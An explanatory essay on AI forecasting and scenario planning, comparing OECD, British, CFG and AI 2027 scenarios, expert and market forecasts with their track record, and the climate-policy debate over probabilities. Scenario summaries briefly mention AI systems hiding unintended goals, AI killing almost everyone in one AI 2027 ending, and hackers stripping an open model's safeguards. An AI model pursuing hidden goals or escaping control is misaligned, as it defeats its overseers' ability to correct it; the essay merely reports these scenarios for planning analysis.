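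The authors call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and don't defend it. They write that Progress Accelerates would come about in 2027 if each doubling were 30% quicker, in 2034 if it were 3% quicker, and by 2037 with no speeding up at all. It is unclear what event these dates refer to. They fit the formula if the scenario begins after about 20 doublings, when the horizon is roughly 270 years, but the authors don't state this threshold. The dates can't refer to the horizon passing one month, since the steady curve does that in the second half of 2030, or to the curve becoming infinite, since with a 3% speed-up that happens in 2045.

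They are still right to publish the dates. A reader who sees only one steep line may take its steepness for a finding. Showing that a change in one assumption from 3% to 30% moves the scenario by seven years makes it clear that the line is only an illustration. They didn't do the same for Progress Slows, though a slowdown of 10% per doubling would fit that story just as well as 30% and would give a horizon of about a week instead of two days.

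### What the markers depend on

Four choices outside the stories also move the software markers.

Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating at 43,830 minutes because they assume that the time horizon is no longer a useful measure for tasks longer than a month. That figure is a calendar month, including nights and weekends, but METR counts working time. A working month has about 10,000 minutes, so the OECD's "month" is nearly four and a half months of work. The difference matters most in Progress Continues, where AI systems do tasks that take a person roughly a month. The scenario's marker of 24 days comes to about 585 hours, or three and a half months in a normal job, although it looks consistent with the story.

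The starting value is also uncertain. The annex gives 137 minutes for GPT-5 in its table and 217 minutes in its text. Starting from 217 minutes, the steady case reaches 39 days by mid-2030, so Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates would have had the same marker, "over 1 month".

The choice of trend has a much larger effect. The seven-month doubling time is METR's average for 2019 to 2025, but in its comparison across domains METR also reported a doubling time of about four months for its software tasks. At four months, the horizon doubles 14 times by mid-2030 and reaches more than four years, counting 24 hours a day. This is 64 times the published marker, whereas the markers for Progress Slows and Progress Continues differ only about tenfold. Progress Continues is the middle path, in which progress stays "at current rates", but the result depends on how many years count as current.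 A planner who treats this scenario as the neutral case is unknowingly using the slower of the two trends.

The time horizon also depends on the success rate used. The scenario descriptions use 50% horizons, but the chart in the annex uses 80% horizons and starts from 26 minutes. After eight doublings, that gives 4.6 days instead of 24 days.

The markers are still useful because they let a reader see how different the four stories are, and the authors say that the extrapolations were one input among many. But the precision of "24 days" comes from arithmetic, not from knowledge about 2030. AI systems also passed the lowest marker, 4.6 hours in Progress Stalls, almost at once. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours.

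The set has nonetheless been influential. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, it contributed foresight to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. So the safety report used the scenarios as background on how far capabilities might develop, not as a source of probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues, in turn, thank the safety report's writing team for its input, and Bengio was one of the nine experts they interviewed. If the two documents describe the same range of futures, they are therefore not two independent opinions.

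### The British set: scores for the whole society

The British set of June 2026 is broader. The Government Office for Science scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six axes: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. Only the capability axis is about what the best systems can do. The five scenarios are a selection from many possible combinations of scores. Experts had narrowed down these combinations by a vote when the office made its first set.

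- **Slow Burn:** Progress slows after 2028, and people use AI widely but rarely let it act alone. Few workers lose their jobs, and the economy gains little.
- **Open Frontier:** Progress slows here too, but freely available systems nearly catch up with the best private ones. Many countries and companies benefit, and so do criminals.
- **Augmented Growth:** AI can do most tasks of a remote worker, but people stay involved in most decisions. The economy booms and many new jobs appear.
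- **Transformation Economy:** AI reaches a similar level, and companies use it to replace large numbers of office workers. Most of the profits go abroad.
- **Take-Off:** From 2029, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The United States and China race each other, and the systems hide goals that their makers never intended.

Several of the OECD's experts had asked for something like this in 2025. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 3 for distribution and 4 for security, while Open Frontier scores 5 and 2. The technology is about equally good in both futures, so the OECD's capability scores could not distinguish them. They differ in who has the technology and how well people can defend themselves against it.

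For the planner at the labour ministry, the British set is more useful because it covers jobs directly. In Slow Burn, the score for labour displacement is 1. The losses fall mostly on junior staff and routine work, and software engineering, customer service and accountancy are among the hardest hit. Many office workers spend their day supervising AI systems, and judgement becomes more valuable. These details can help her decide what to teach, but the score has no unit. A 1 could stand for 50,000 lost jobs or 300,000, so she can't work out how many course places to cut.

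Scores from the two sets also mean different things. On the OECD's scales, a 5 is roughly human performance. The Government Office for Science sets its endpoints relative to the present and to what seems plausible by 2030, so a 1 for capability still means systems substantially more capable than today's. The British set therefore has no scenario in which progress stops, and a department that tests a policy against all five of its scenarios will not have tested it against the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario.

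The office used METR's time horizons as one of many sources but did not assign time horizons to its scenarios. It states that its capability levels are not a simple extrapolation of any one benchmark. The set therefore avoids the problems of base, trend and unit that affect the OECD's markers, but it is harder to check, because people could disagree in 2030 about whether to rate capability 2 or 3.

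The British scenarios leave out any action by the government that commissioned them, just as the emissions scenarios of 2000 left out new climate policies. Officials can then add a policy and ask what it would change. The authors also generally assume that more capable AI will be used more, though they admit that law, cost or distrust could prevent this.

### Stories with branches

*The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, presents five scenarios. They differ mainly in whether AI research automates itself and speeds up or progress levels off, and in whether a single dominant actor or many competitors develop advanced AI. Each scenario begins with a list of assumptions and splits into two endings.

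To compare its scenarios, CFG projected the computing power used to train AI systems and the share of AI research the systems do themselves. It describes the results as "directional insights rather than precise predictions". The OECD's task lengths measure what systems can do, while CFG's numbers concern what goes into making them. The stories often explain how one number leads to another. In the Take-off scenario, AI agents double the pace of work on algorithms by mid-2026, but overall innovation speeds up by only 1.5 times because companies don't have enough chips to run all the experiments. By summer 2028, the leading systems have used nearly 10,000 times as much computing power in training as GPT-4, a scale that Hobbs and colleagues thought developers could reach by 2030.

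A claim like the 1.5 is still the authors' judgement, but they have shown what they based it on. Readers can therefore disagree with it more usefully than with a task length alone. Someone who thinks that chips will be plentiful, for example, knows which way to change the number.

The branches also show that a number may do little to predict the outcome. In the Plateau scenario, progress weakens until 2027, when a fictional company called FrontierAI makes one last attempt with five times as much computing power as any public model had used. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better, AI shares crash, and people spend the next few years learning to use the technology well. In the other, the attempt succeeds, a competitor releases a similar system for anyone to download, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. Both endings start from the same computing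 power in the same year, so a planner who tracked only computing power could not predict which would happen.

The people behind these sets know one another's work. CFG thanks Hobbs and Docherty for their contributions, along with Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the research group that published the best-known AI scenario of 2025.

### *AI 2027*: a story with a date

Kokotajlo, Lifland, the writer Scott Alexander and two colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a single story that follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through the next few years, often month by month. By early 2027 the company has AI systems that write software better than the best human programmers. It uses them to speed up its research, and by about the end of the year it has systems far more capable than people. The story then splits. In one ending the race with China continues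 and AI eventually kills almost everyone, and in the other the company slows down and people keep control.

The OECD fixed the year and varied the capability. *AI 2027* has one path for capability, and its most prominent number is the date. It also describes each step in far more detail than a set of four or five scenarios has room for. This detail makes the story easier to criticise, because a reader can point to the month in which it stops being believable.

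The authors noted that, by publication, their median for human-level AI was somewhat later than the date in the story, which was closer to their *mode*, the single most likely year. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work on the story began but had moved to 2028 by the time it came out, and some of his co-authors expected human-level AI later still.

The mode and the median differ whenever a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster in April 2025 puts the median for human-level AI four years away, in April 2029, and the probabilities form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.8. The most likely moment is 2.1 years away, in mid-2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is 32%. The forecaster could honestly write a story set in 2027 while believing that human-level AI will probably arrive later. These numbers are invented, but the mode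 comes before the median in any forecast of this shape.

Many readers nevertheless took *AI 2027* as a prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2027. The title encouraged this, and the story was much more prominent than the explanation about medians. The authors had also published separate forecasts with full probability distributions, but most readers never opened them. When the authors later gave longer estimates, some newspapers reported that they had postponed their date, although 2027 had not been their median at publication.

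## How are probability ranges for AI made, and how have they done?

Forecasters build probability ranges for AI from judgement, from data, or from both. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) say that extending a trend is the most widely used statistical method, and that surveys and interviews are the most common ways to collect judgement. In their best example of success, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 to 1995, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Most other early forecasts of AI did badly, perhaps because they concerned vague concepts such as "machine intelligence", which had no measure like a chess rating.

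### Expert panels

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds, which drew on 339 experts, 60 *superforecasters* (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute pays experts about $2,000 a year and offers prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

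Each expert gives a probability when the question is whether something will happen, and usually the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles when it is about a quantity. The institute fits a curve to these percentiles to get a full distribution. It uses a beta distribution for quantities with both a floor and a ceiling, such as a percentage, and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit. Then it averages the experts' curves into a *pooled distribution*. No expert states the 5th or 95th percentile, so the tails come from the shape of the fitted curve, and Murphy and colleagues warn that the tails may be less reliable.

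A survey of this kind produces several ranges that readers can easily confuse. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030.

- The typical expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%. This range shows how unsure individual experts are.
- The middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%. This range shows how much they disagree.
- The middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. This range includes both.

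Across all questions of this type, about half of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. A newspaper that prints only the range of experts' medians therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty. The pooled distribution isn't ideal either, because averaging well-calibrated forecasts this way produces a miscalibrated one.

### Platforms and large surveys

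On Metaculus, a forecasting website, anyone can draw a probability curve over possible dates and change it at any time. The site combines the curves and gives recent ones more weight. In July 2026, the median date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system, which must also pass a robotics test. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that estimates on questions like these had fallen from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025.

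Manifold is a similar site where people bet play money. In its market *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, traders bet separately on many thresholds, so the prices together form a probability distribution without any one trader having to specify it. On 1 February 2026, traders gave a 71% chance that the year's longest 50% horizon would exceed 16 hours, 53% that it would exceed 20, 34% that it would exceed 24 and 14% that it would exceed 40. Their median was therefore just over 20 hours, and the middle half of their distribution ran from about 15 hours to 31.

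AI Impacts, a research group, surveys thousands of researchers who have published AI papers. It asks some how likely a milestone is to arrive by a given year, and others in what year the chance of its having arrived will reach a given level. It then fits curves to the answers and averages the curves. In the 2023 survey, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier.

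### Working a range from a trend

A trend can also give a range without a survey. Suppose that the best AI system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and that a forecaster wants a range for December 2027, 22 months later. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it will reach

$$H=12\times 2^{22/d}\ \text{hours}$$

METR's average doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025 gives about 106 hours, or less than three working weeks. METR also reported a four-month doubling time for software tasks, which gives about 540 hours, or more than three months of work. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance to a doubling time between four and seven months therefore has an 80% interval of 106 to 540 hours. If the number of doublings follows a bell curve, the median is about 240 hours.

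A modest uncertainty about the rate has produced a fivefold spread, and the spread grows with time. After $m$ months, the top of the interval is $2^{m(1/4-1/7)}$ times the bottom, which is about 2.4 times after one year, five times after 22 months, and 74 times by the end of 2030. This is partly why the planner's forecaster gave her such a wide interval for that year.

The calculation so far treats the starting value of 12 hours as exact, but METR's 95% confidence interval for it ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If we treat the errors in the starting value and the rate as independent bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the 80% interval for December 2027 widens to roughly 75 to 770 hours. Its top is then about ten times its bottom, instead of five times.

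Even this wider interval assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 30% longer, as in the OECD's Progress Slows scenario, the horizon reaches about 70 hours. If the first takes four months and each later one is 10% quicker, it reaches about 2,300 hours, three times the top of the wider interval. To include these possibilities, the forecaster has to judge how likely a slowdown or a speed-up is, because the trend line doesn't provide those probabilities. An interval from a fitted trend therefore leaves out the uncertainty that matters most over several years, even though it may look more objective than an expert's guess.

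### Simulation models and the dispute over AI Futures

In a simulation, forecasters try to include some of the causes behind the trend. They give a probability distribution for each uncertain input, such as growth in computing power. A computer then draws a value from each distribution and calculates when a milestone arrives, repeating this thousands of times. The share of runs in which the milestone arrives by 2030 is the forecast probability that it will arrive by then.

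The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has the best-known model of this kind. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the original model, the project used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, an Automated Coder would need.

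According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August the group reported that its timelines had again become slightly shorter, and that it was somewhat more confident because it had improved its model and evidence.

Forecasters working on *AI 2027* disagreed sharply about when superhuman coders would arrive. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timeline forecast behind the story, expected the wait to be about three times as long as the others did. Six months after publication, it pointed out that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also had much longer timelines and described the obstacle for coding agents as "actually making it work".

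The group's forecasters also adjust the model's output to reach what they call an all-things-considered view. One AI Futures Project forecaster said that the largest difference between his adjustments and Kokotajlo's was probably "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo thought that extending the progress of coding agents seemed to lead to an Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while his colleague's intuition was that it would take longer. The same forecaster said he did not fully understand Kokotajlo's argument that AI systems may eventually improve so fast that their horizons always stay ahead of the tasks they need to do. The forecasters deserve credit for saying this openly, but an outsider can't reproduce their published medians by running the model, and a date as precise as "mid-2028" depends a good deal on intuition.

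Such intuitions can also be unstable. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first said his forecast was between those of the two forecasters, then checked his numbers and found this was inaccurate.

Time horizons also depend on the tasks and success rate chosen. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a horizon of only hours or days at 90% reliability. A modeller who anchors the Automated Coder to a horizon therefore has to decide which tasks and success rate represent a software engineer's job, and data on past growth can't settle that choice.

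Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test influential models like this one by challenging their main assumptions and comparing their predictions with events. A METR researcher has made a small start by publishing a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). The simplified version helps outsiders see whether a conclusion depends on the fuller model's extra detail.

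A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its range. One of the project's authors replied that it should on average, but that the range could easily widen if progress turned out slower. The distribution has a long tail of late dates, and the project expects computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly in later years. A later median would therefore come with more years of uncertainty on either side. This answer is reasonable, and it means a wider range after a year of data would not prove the model had failed.

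### The record so far

The table compares median forecasts with what happened. Most of the forecasts come from a survey by AI Digest, a group that explains AI to the public, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025 about a year in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

| Quantity | Forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
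|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | LEAP experts | 31% | 40.7% |
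| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (programming), 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | at least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The AI Digest forecasters predicted benchmark scores well but expected only about half of the companies' actual revenue. They were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who gave later dates predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who gave earlier ones, so accuracy in forecasting benchmarks a year ahead is little help in deciding whose long-range date to trust.

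On FrontierMath, LEAP's experts were further from the result than the AI Digest group, although they answered months later. This may be partly because LEAP's organisers told them the best score was 19%, whereas AI Digest's organisers listed 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 system. Still, the result fell just inside the typical LEAP expert's range, from 23.3% (25th percentile) to 41.3% (75th percentile), so judging the forecast by its median alone would be too harsh.

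LEAP did worse on programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts surveyed in November and December 2025 gave a median forecast of 14% for the best LiveCodeBench Pro Hard score in 2026, and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecasts were too low, but the improvement was smaller than the percentages make it seem. The test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier systems had already solved three between them, though no single one had solved more than one.

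The forecast of the 80% time horizon also looks likely to be too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. For the expert median to be right, the record would have to rise by only about 10% in the rest of the year. Even at the slower, seven-month doubling time, it would pass six hours by the end of the year.

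Forecasters in an older contest also underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which is when one did. Across this result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. These are poor results, but progress in language models drove all four outcomes, so they count for less than four independent misses would.

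The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So their low AI forecasts did not come from a general habit of underestimating technology.

In the contest, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend formula. But extending a trend can also give poor forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra noted that the trend in time horizons since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. That was below her own median of 24 hours, which she soon thought much too low.

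Some of the boldest forecasters have instead overestimated progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* acknowledges that Kokotajlo and a colleague did worst on RE-Bench in the AI Digest survey for this reason. The evidence supports raising a typical panel's short-term AI forecasts somewhat, but not moving every forecast towards the fastest one.

### Why the long-range dates differ so much

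Most forecasts that matter to planners can't be scored yet. The institute can already score LEAP's benchmark forecasts for 2025, but it must wait until 2030 or 2040 to score many of the others. It also found no link between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions from 2022 and their beliefs about the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. There is therefore little evidence for adopting the long-range views of the best short-term forecasters.

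The definition used in a question can change the forecast date by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" but 2116 for "full automation of labour", although the terms sound alike and the same population of researchers answered both questions. Sarma and colleagues also report that changing a question's wording can shift the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. If a median moves by five years between two surveys, readers should first check that the question was the same.

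LEAP's demanding definition of artificial general intelligence requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. If it does happen, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

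People often shorten this to "experts expect AGI in 2050", which drops the condition. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5) and would reach even odds in the late 2050s. The Metaculus date of 2032 uses a different definition and comes from a different group, so the gap of almost two decades doesn't measure disagreement about one event.

Reporting can introduce further errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's first account of LEAP presented the expected share of panellists who would choose each of three named scenarios as the probability of that scenario. Readers' comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* note that it corrected this after critics explained the mistake. Good Judgment, the company that supplies LEAP's superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a later blog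 post summary lacked nuance found in the full report.

Doubt about the model itself is the hardest kind to include in a range. An expert who answers a LEAP question can widen her range because the whole trend might break, but nobody can tell from her three numbers whether she did. Experiments on overconfidence suggest that people usually make their ranges too narrow. If a hundred experts all look at the same chart of METR's results, their agreement is little evidence that the chart measures the right thing.

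### What ranges make possible

Despite these faults, numerical forecasts can be scored, which is how we know about the forecasters' errors. The OECD's four scenarios can't be scored this way because the OECD never said how likely each was. Forecasters can also design their predictions to be scored. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) sets an easier and a harder task in each of five categories, and gives AI systems about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. If those probabilities are accurate, AI systems should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, although ten predictions are too few to prove much.

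A single surprise proves even less. On 9 May 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that the best score on this set of especially hard problems would be 90% or more by the end of the year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed that level in September. The traders may have been unlucky, but a run of such surprises would show that their probabilities were wrong.

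Forecasters can also calculate how much to change their probabilities when new evidence arrives. In Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR* (2025), traders in mid-December 2025 gave a 44% chance that the best 50% horizon would be below eight hours and a 15% chance that it would be 16 hours or more. METR later measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which ruled out the outcomes below eight hours. Someone who learned only that the horizon had passed eight hours, and rescaled the remaining probabilities, would have raised the chance of 16 hours or more from 15% to 26%. The same measurement passed the OECD's marker for its Progress Stalls scenario, but readers couldn't calculate from the OECD's set how much more likely the other three scenarios had become.

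Forecasts of the same quantity for the same date are also easy to compare. Cotra and the Manifold traders both forecast the longest 50% horizon of 2026, and the planner at the labour ministry can see that their medians, 24 hours and a little over 20 hours, are close. She can't compare the OECD's capability scores with the British ones this way.

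## Do planners need probabilities?

The best-known argument over whether planners need probabilities took place in *Nature* in 2001. The IPCC had just published a range of 1.4 to 5.8 °C for global warming over the century, without saying how likely any part of it was. The top of its previous range had been 3.5 °C. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, wanted experts to estimate the likelihoods, but Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the emissions scenarios behind the range, disagreed.

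### The two arguments

Schneider started from the idea that a policymaker has to weigh how likely a harm is as well as how bad it would be. According to the IPCC's later account of the dispute, he expected confusion if experts gave no probabilities, because users would pick a scenario arbitrarily or assume that all of them were equally likely. Since users would end up with probabilities either way, it would be better for experts to supply them. This argument assumes that the experts' estimates are better than the ones users make up.

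Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, answered that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is likeliest. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on frequencies, such as how often a river floods, but that society's future happens only once and depends on what people choose, so there are no frequencies to count. Grübler and several colleagues added a practical reason in 2002. The IPCC's lead authors had agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was well enough accepted and documented to pass review.

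In *The Case for Climate Change Action*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Schneider (2003) illustrated what planners lose without probabilities. He took three values for climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. These were 1.1, 2.0 and 6.8 °C, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a published estimate. He combined each value with two emissions scenarios, the fossil-intensive A1FI and the cleaner A1T, and looked at which combinations passed 3.5 °C of warming before 2100. The middle and high sensitivities passed it under A1FI, but only the high one did under A1T.

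It follows that the chance of passing 3.5 °C is between 50% and 90% if the world follows A1FI, and between 10% and 50% if it follows A1T. But Schneider pointed out that nobody could get a single probability from his chart, because the two scenarios had none. Suppose, to keep things simple, that these are the only two possible futures and that A1FI has probability $w$. The chance of passing the threshold is then at least

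$$0.5w+0.1(1-w)=0.1+0.4w$$

This comes to 14% if A1FI has a 10% chance and 46% if it has a 90% chance. A policymaker could reasonably respond differently to those two figures, even though the climate science is the same in both. Schneider thought researchers should estimate the missing probabilities next, but he expected the answers to stay "controversial and assumption-bound" for a long time.

### Are the premises true?

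Schneider was right that users supply their own probabilities. Scientists and popular writers treated RCP8.5 as business as usual, and many readers took *AI 2027* as a forecast for 2027 although its authors' median estimates were later.

It is harder to show that the experts' numbers are better. Two groups soon put probabilities on the IPCC's warming range. Reilly and colleagues gave 90% limits of 1.1 and 4.5 °C, while Wigley and Raper used different methods and got 1.7 to 4.9 °C. Both upper limits are about a degree below the IPCC's 5.8 °C, so either estimate would have helped a coastal planner who assumed that 5.8 °C was as likely as 3 °C. Both groups could still be wrong, and nobody can check their calibration until the end of the century.

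*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) raises two further objections to probabilities. The first is that people tend to treat any probability distribution as a true description of the future, even when it only summarises somebody's assumptions. The second is that people find an expert's probabilities most credible when those fit their own values and priorities, so an official who dislikes one forecast can look for another forecaster. The second objection is a weak reason to prefer scenarios, because officials can just as easily choose a scenario they like.

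Grübler and Nakicenovic's argument from frequencies proves less than they wanted. A probability can also express a degree of belief, even though nobody can rerun the twenty-first century, and we can compare a forecaster's past probabilities with how often the events happened. If she has been well calibrated on many unrelated events, we have some reason to trust her next probability, even if the event is unique. Nakicenovic himself had helped to estimate probability distributions for technological change. But forecasters' track records cover events a few months or years away, so they give little support to a forecast for 2100 and somewhat more to one for 2030.

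People forecast human choices every day, though such choices are hard to forecast. Banks estimate how many borrowers will stop paying, and pollsters estimate how people will vote. A forecaster can also estimate how likely a government is to restrict chip exports. Human choice is a much stronger argument against probabilities when the choice is the planner's own. If she is deciding whether to fund retraining, it would be odd for an adviser to tell her that there is a 60% chance she will. She needs to know what would happen if she funds it and if she doesn't, which is a reason for conditional forecasts.

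A published forecast can also change what people do. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, considered this problem largely intractable for prediction. For example, Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of chip power became a target for the whole industry, and Sarma and colleagues quote him calling such a trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The problem is as much a reason for caution about publishing scenarios as about publishing numbers, because a government that reads a frightening scenario may pass a law that prevents it, and a company that reads an exciting one may invest to bring it about.

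### Only classes have useful probabilities

Grübler and Nakicenovic's argument is stronger if we take it to be about fully detailed scenarios, since any one of these has practically no chance of coming true exactly. But according to the IPCC, Dessai and Hulme argued that people can judge one cluster of very similar scenarios to be more or less likely than another, though they can't get an objective probability distribution from the set of scenarios itself.

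The planner's third story shows how much the boundaries matter. In that story AI systems take over most AI research, and the 50% time horizon reaches sixteen working years by the end of 2030. Her forecaster gives a 19% chance of a horizon at least that long. Suppose he adds that, if this happens, there is a 50% chance that only two or three companies own the systems. If that happens too, he gives a 30% chance that governments race one another for access. The probability of all three together is

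$$0.19\times0.5\times0.3=0.0285$$

or about 3%. If the story also names the month in which the race begins, the probability falls well below 1%. There is no contradiction between 19%, 3% and less than 1%, because they are the probabilities of different classes.

The planner should therefore choose boundaries that fit her decision. If programmers lose their jobs whenever the horizon passes sixteen working years, she should use 19%, because it makes no difference to her who owns the systems. If she used 3% because the briefing mentioned companies and governments, she would greatly underestimate the danger. If programmers could also lose their jobs in some other way, such as a financial crash, she should count those futures too, even though no story in her briefing describes them.

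Detailed storylines make this mistake easy. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely, but it can make the story feel more likely and other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine. A planner who has read one vivid account of how programmers lose their jobs may prepare for that account and overlook other ways it could happen.

### A retraining reserve

Suppose the planner can set up a retraining reserve now for 10 million. If the horizon passes sixteen working years, the reserve will prevent losses of 100 million from unemployment. In any other future it will do nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that the horizon passes sixteen years. The reserve is worth having on average if

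$$100p>10,\quad\text{that is, if } p>10\%$$

A measure that costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$ pays for itself when the probability $p$ of that loss is greater than $C/L$. This ratio is the *break-even probability*.

The planner can't settle the matter with three scenarios and no probabilities. She knows only that the money is well spent in the fast scenario and wasted in the two slower ones. She might give each scenario a third, which is well above 10%, and set up the reserve. But if the authors had divided the two slower scenarios into eleven, equal weights would give the fast one only 8.3%, and she would keep her money. Her decision would change even though nothing about AI had, and the authors may have chosen the number of scenarios to suit the length of the document. Equal weighting also ignores plausibility, so every scenario in a set of five gets 20%, however far-fetched it is.

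With the break-even probability, she only has to ask whether futures with a horizon above sixteen working years have more than a 10% chance, rather than how likely the fast story is. Her forecaster puts that chance at 19% and a more bullish one puts it at 40%, so both would advise her to set up the reserve. She needs a better forecast only if the credible estimates fall on both sides of 10%. That would happen if the losses began at forty working years instead of sixteen, because her forecaster puts the chance of passing forty years at exactly 10%.

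A rough limit on a probability can therefore be enough. In 2003, Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University similarly suggested that researchers use bounding analysis, among other methods, in climate assessments to narrow the range of possible answers, even if full understanding remained decades away.

A planner can justify some measures without probabilities. Suppose better statistics on hiring would cost the ministry 2 million and save it 3 million in the chip-shortage story, 5 million in the steady one and 8 million in the fast one. The statistics save more than they cost in every story, so she doesn't need to know which is likeliest. This holds only if the stories cover the futures that matter and she has money for every such measure. If she can afford only one of two measures, and the other would save 7, 5 and 3 million in the same stories for the same price, she has to consider how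 likely each story is.

### Three ways to choose

The break-even probability came from the *expected value* rule. For each option, the planner multiplies the cost of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the lowest total. This is the standard rule when people trust the probabilities.

A planner can use *minimax regret* without probabilities. The regret of an option in a scenario is how much more it costs than the best option for that scenario. The planner finds each option's largest regret across the scenarios and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Without the reserve, her largest regret is 90 million, because in the fast story she loses 100 million when she could have spent 10 million. With the reserve, it is the 10 million she wastes in the slower stories, so under this rule she sets up the reserve.

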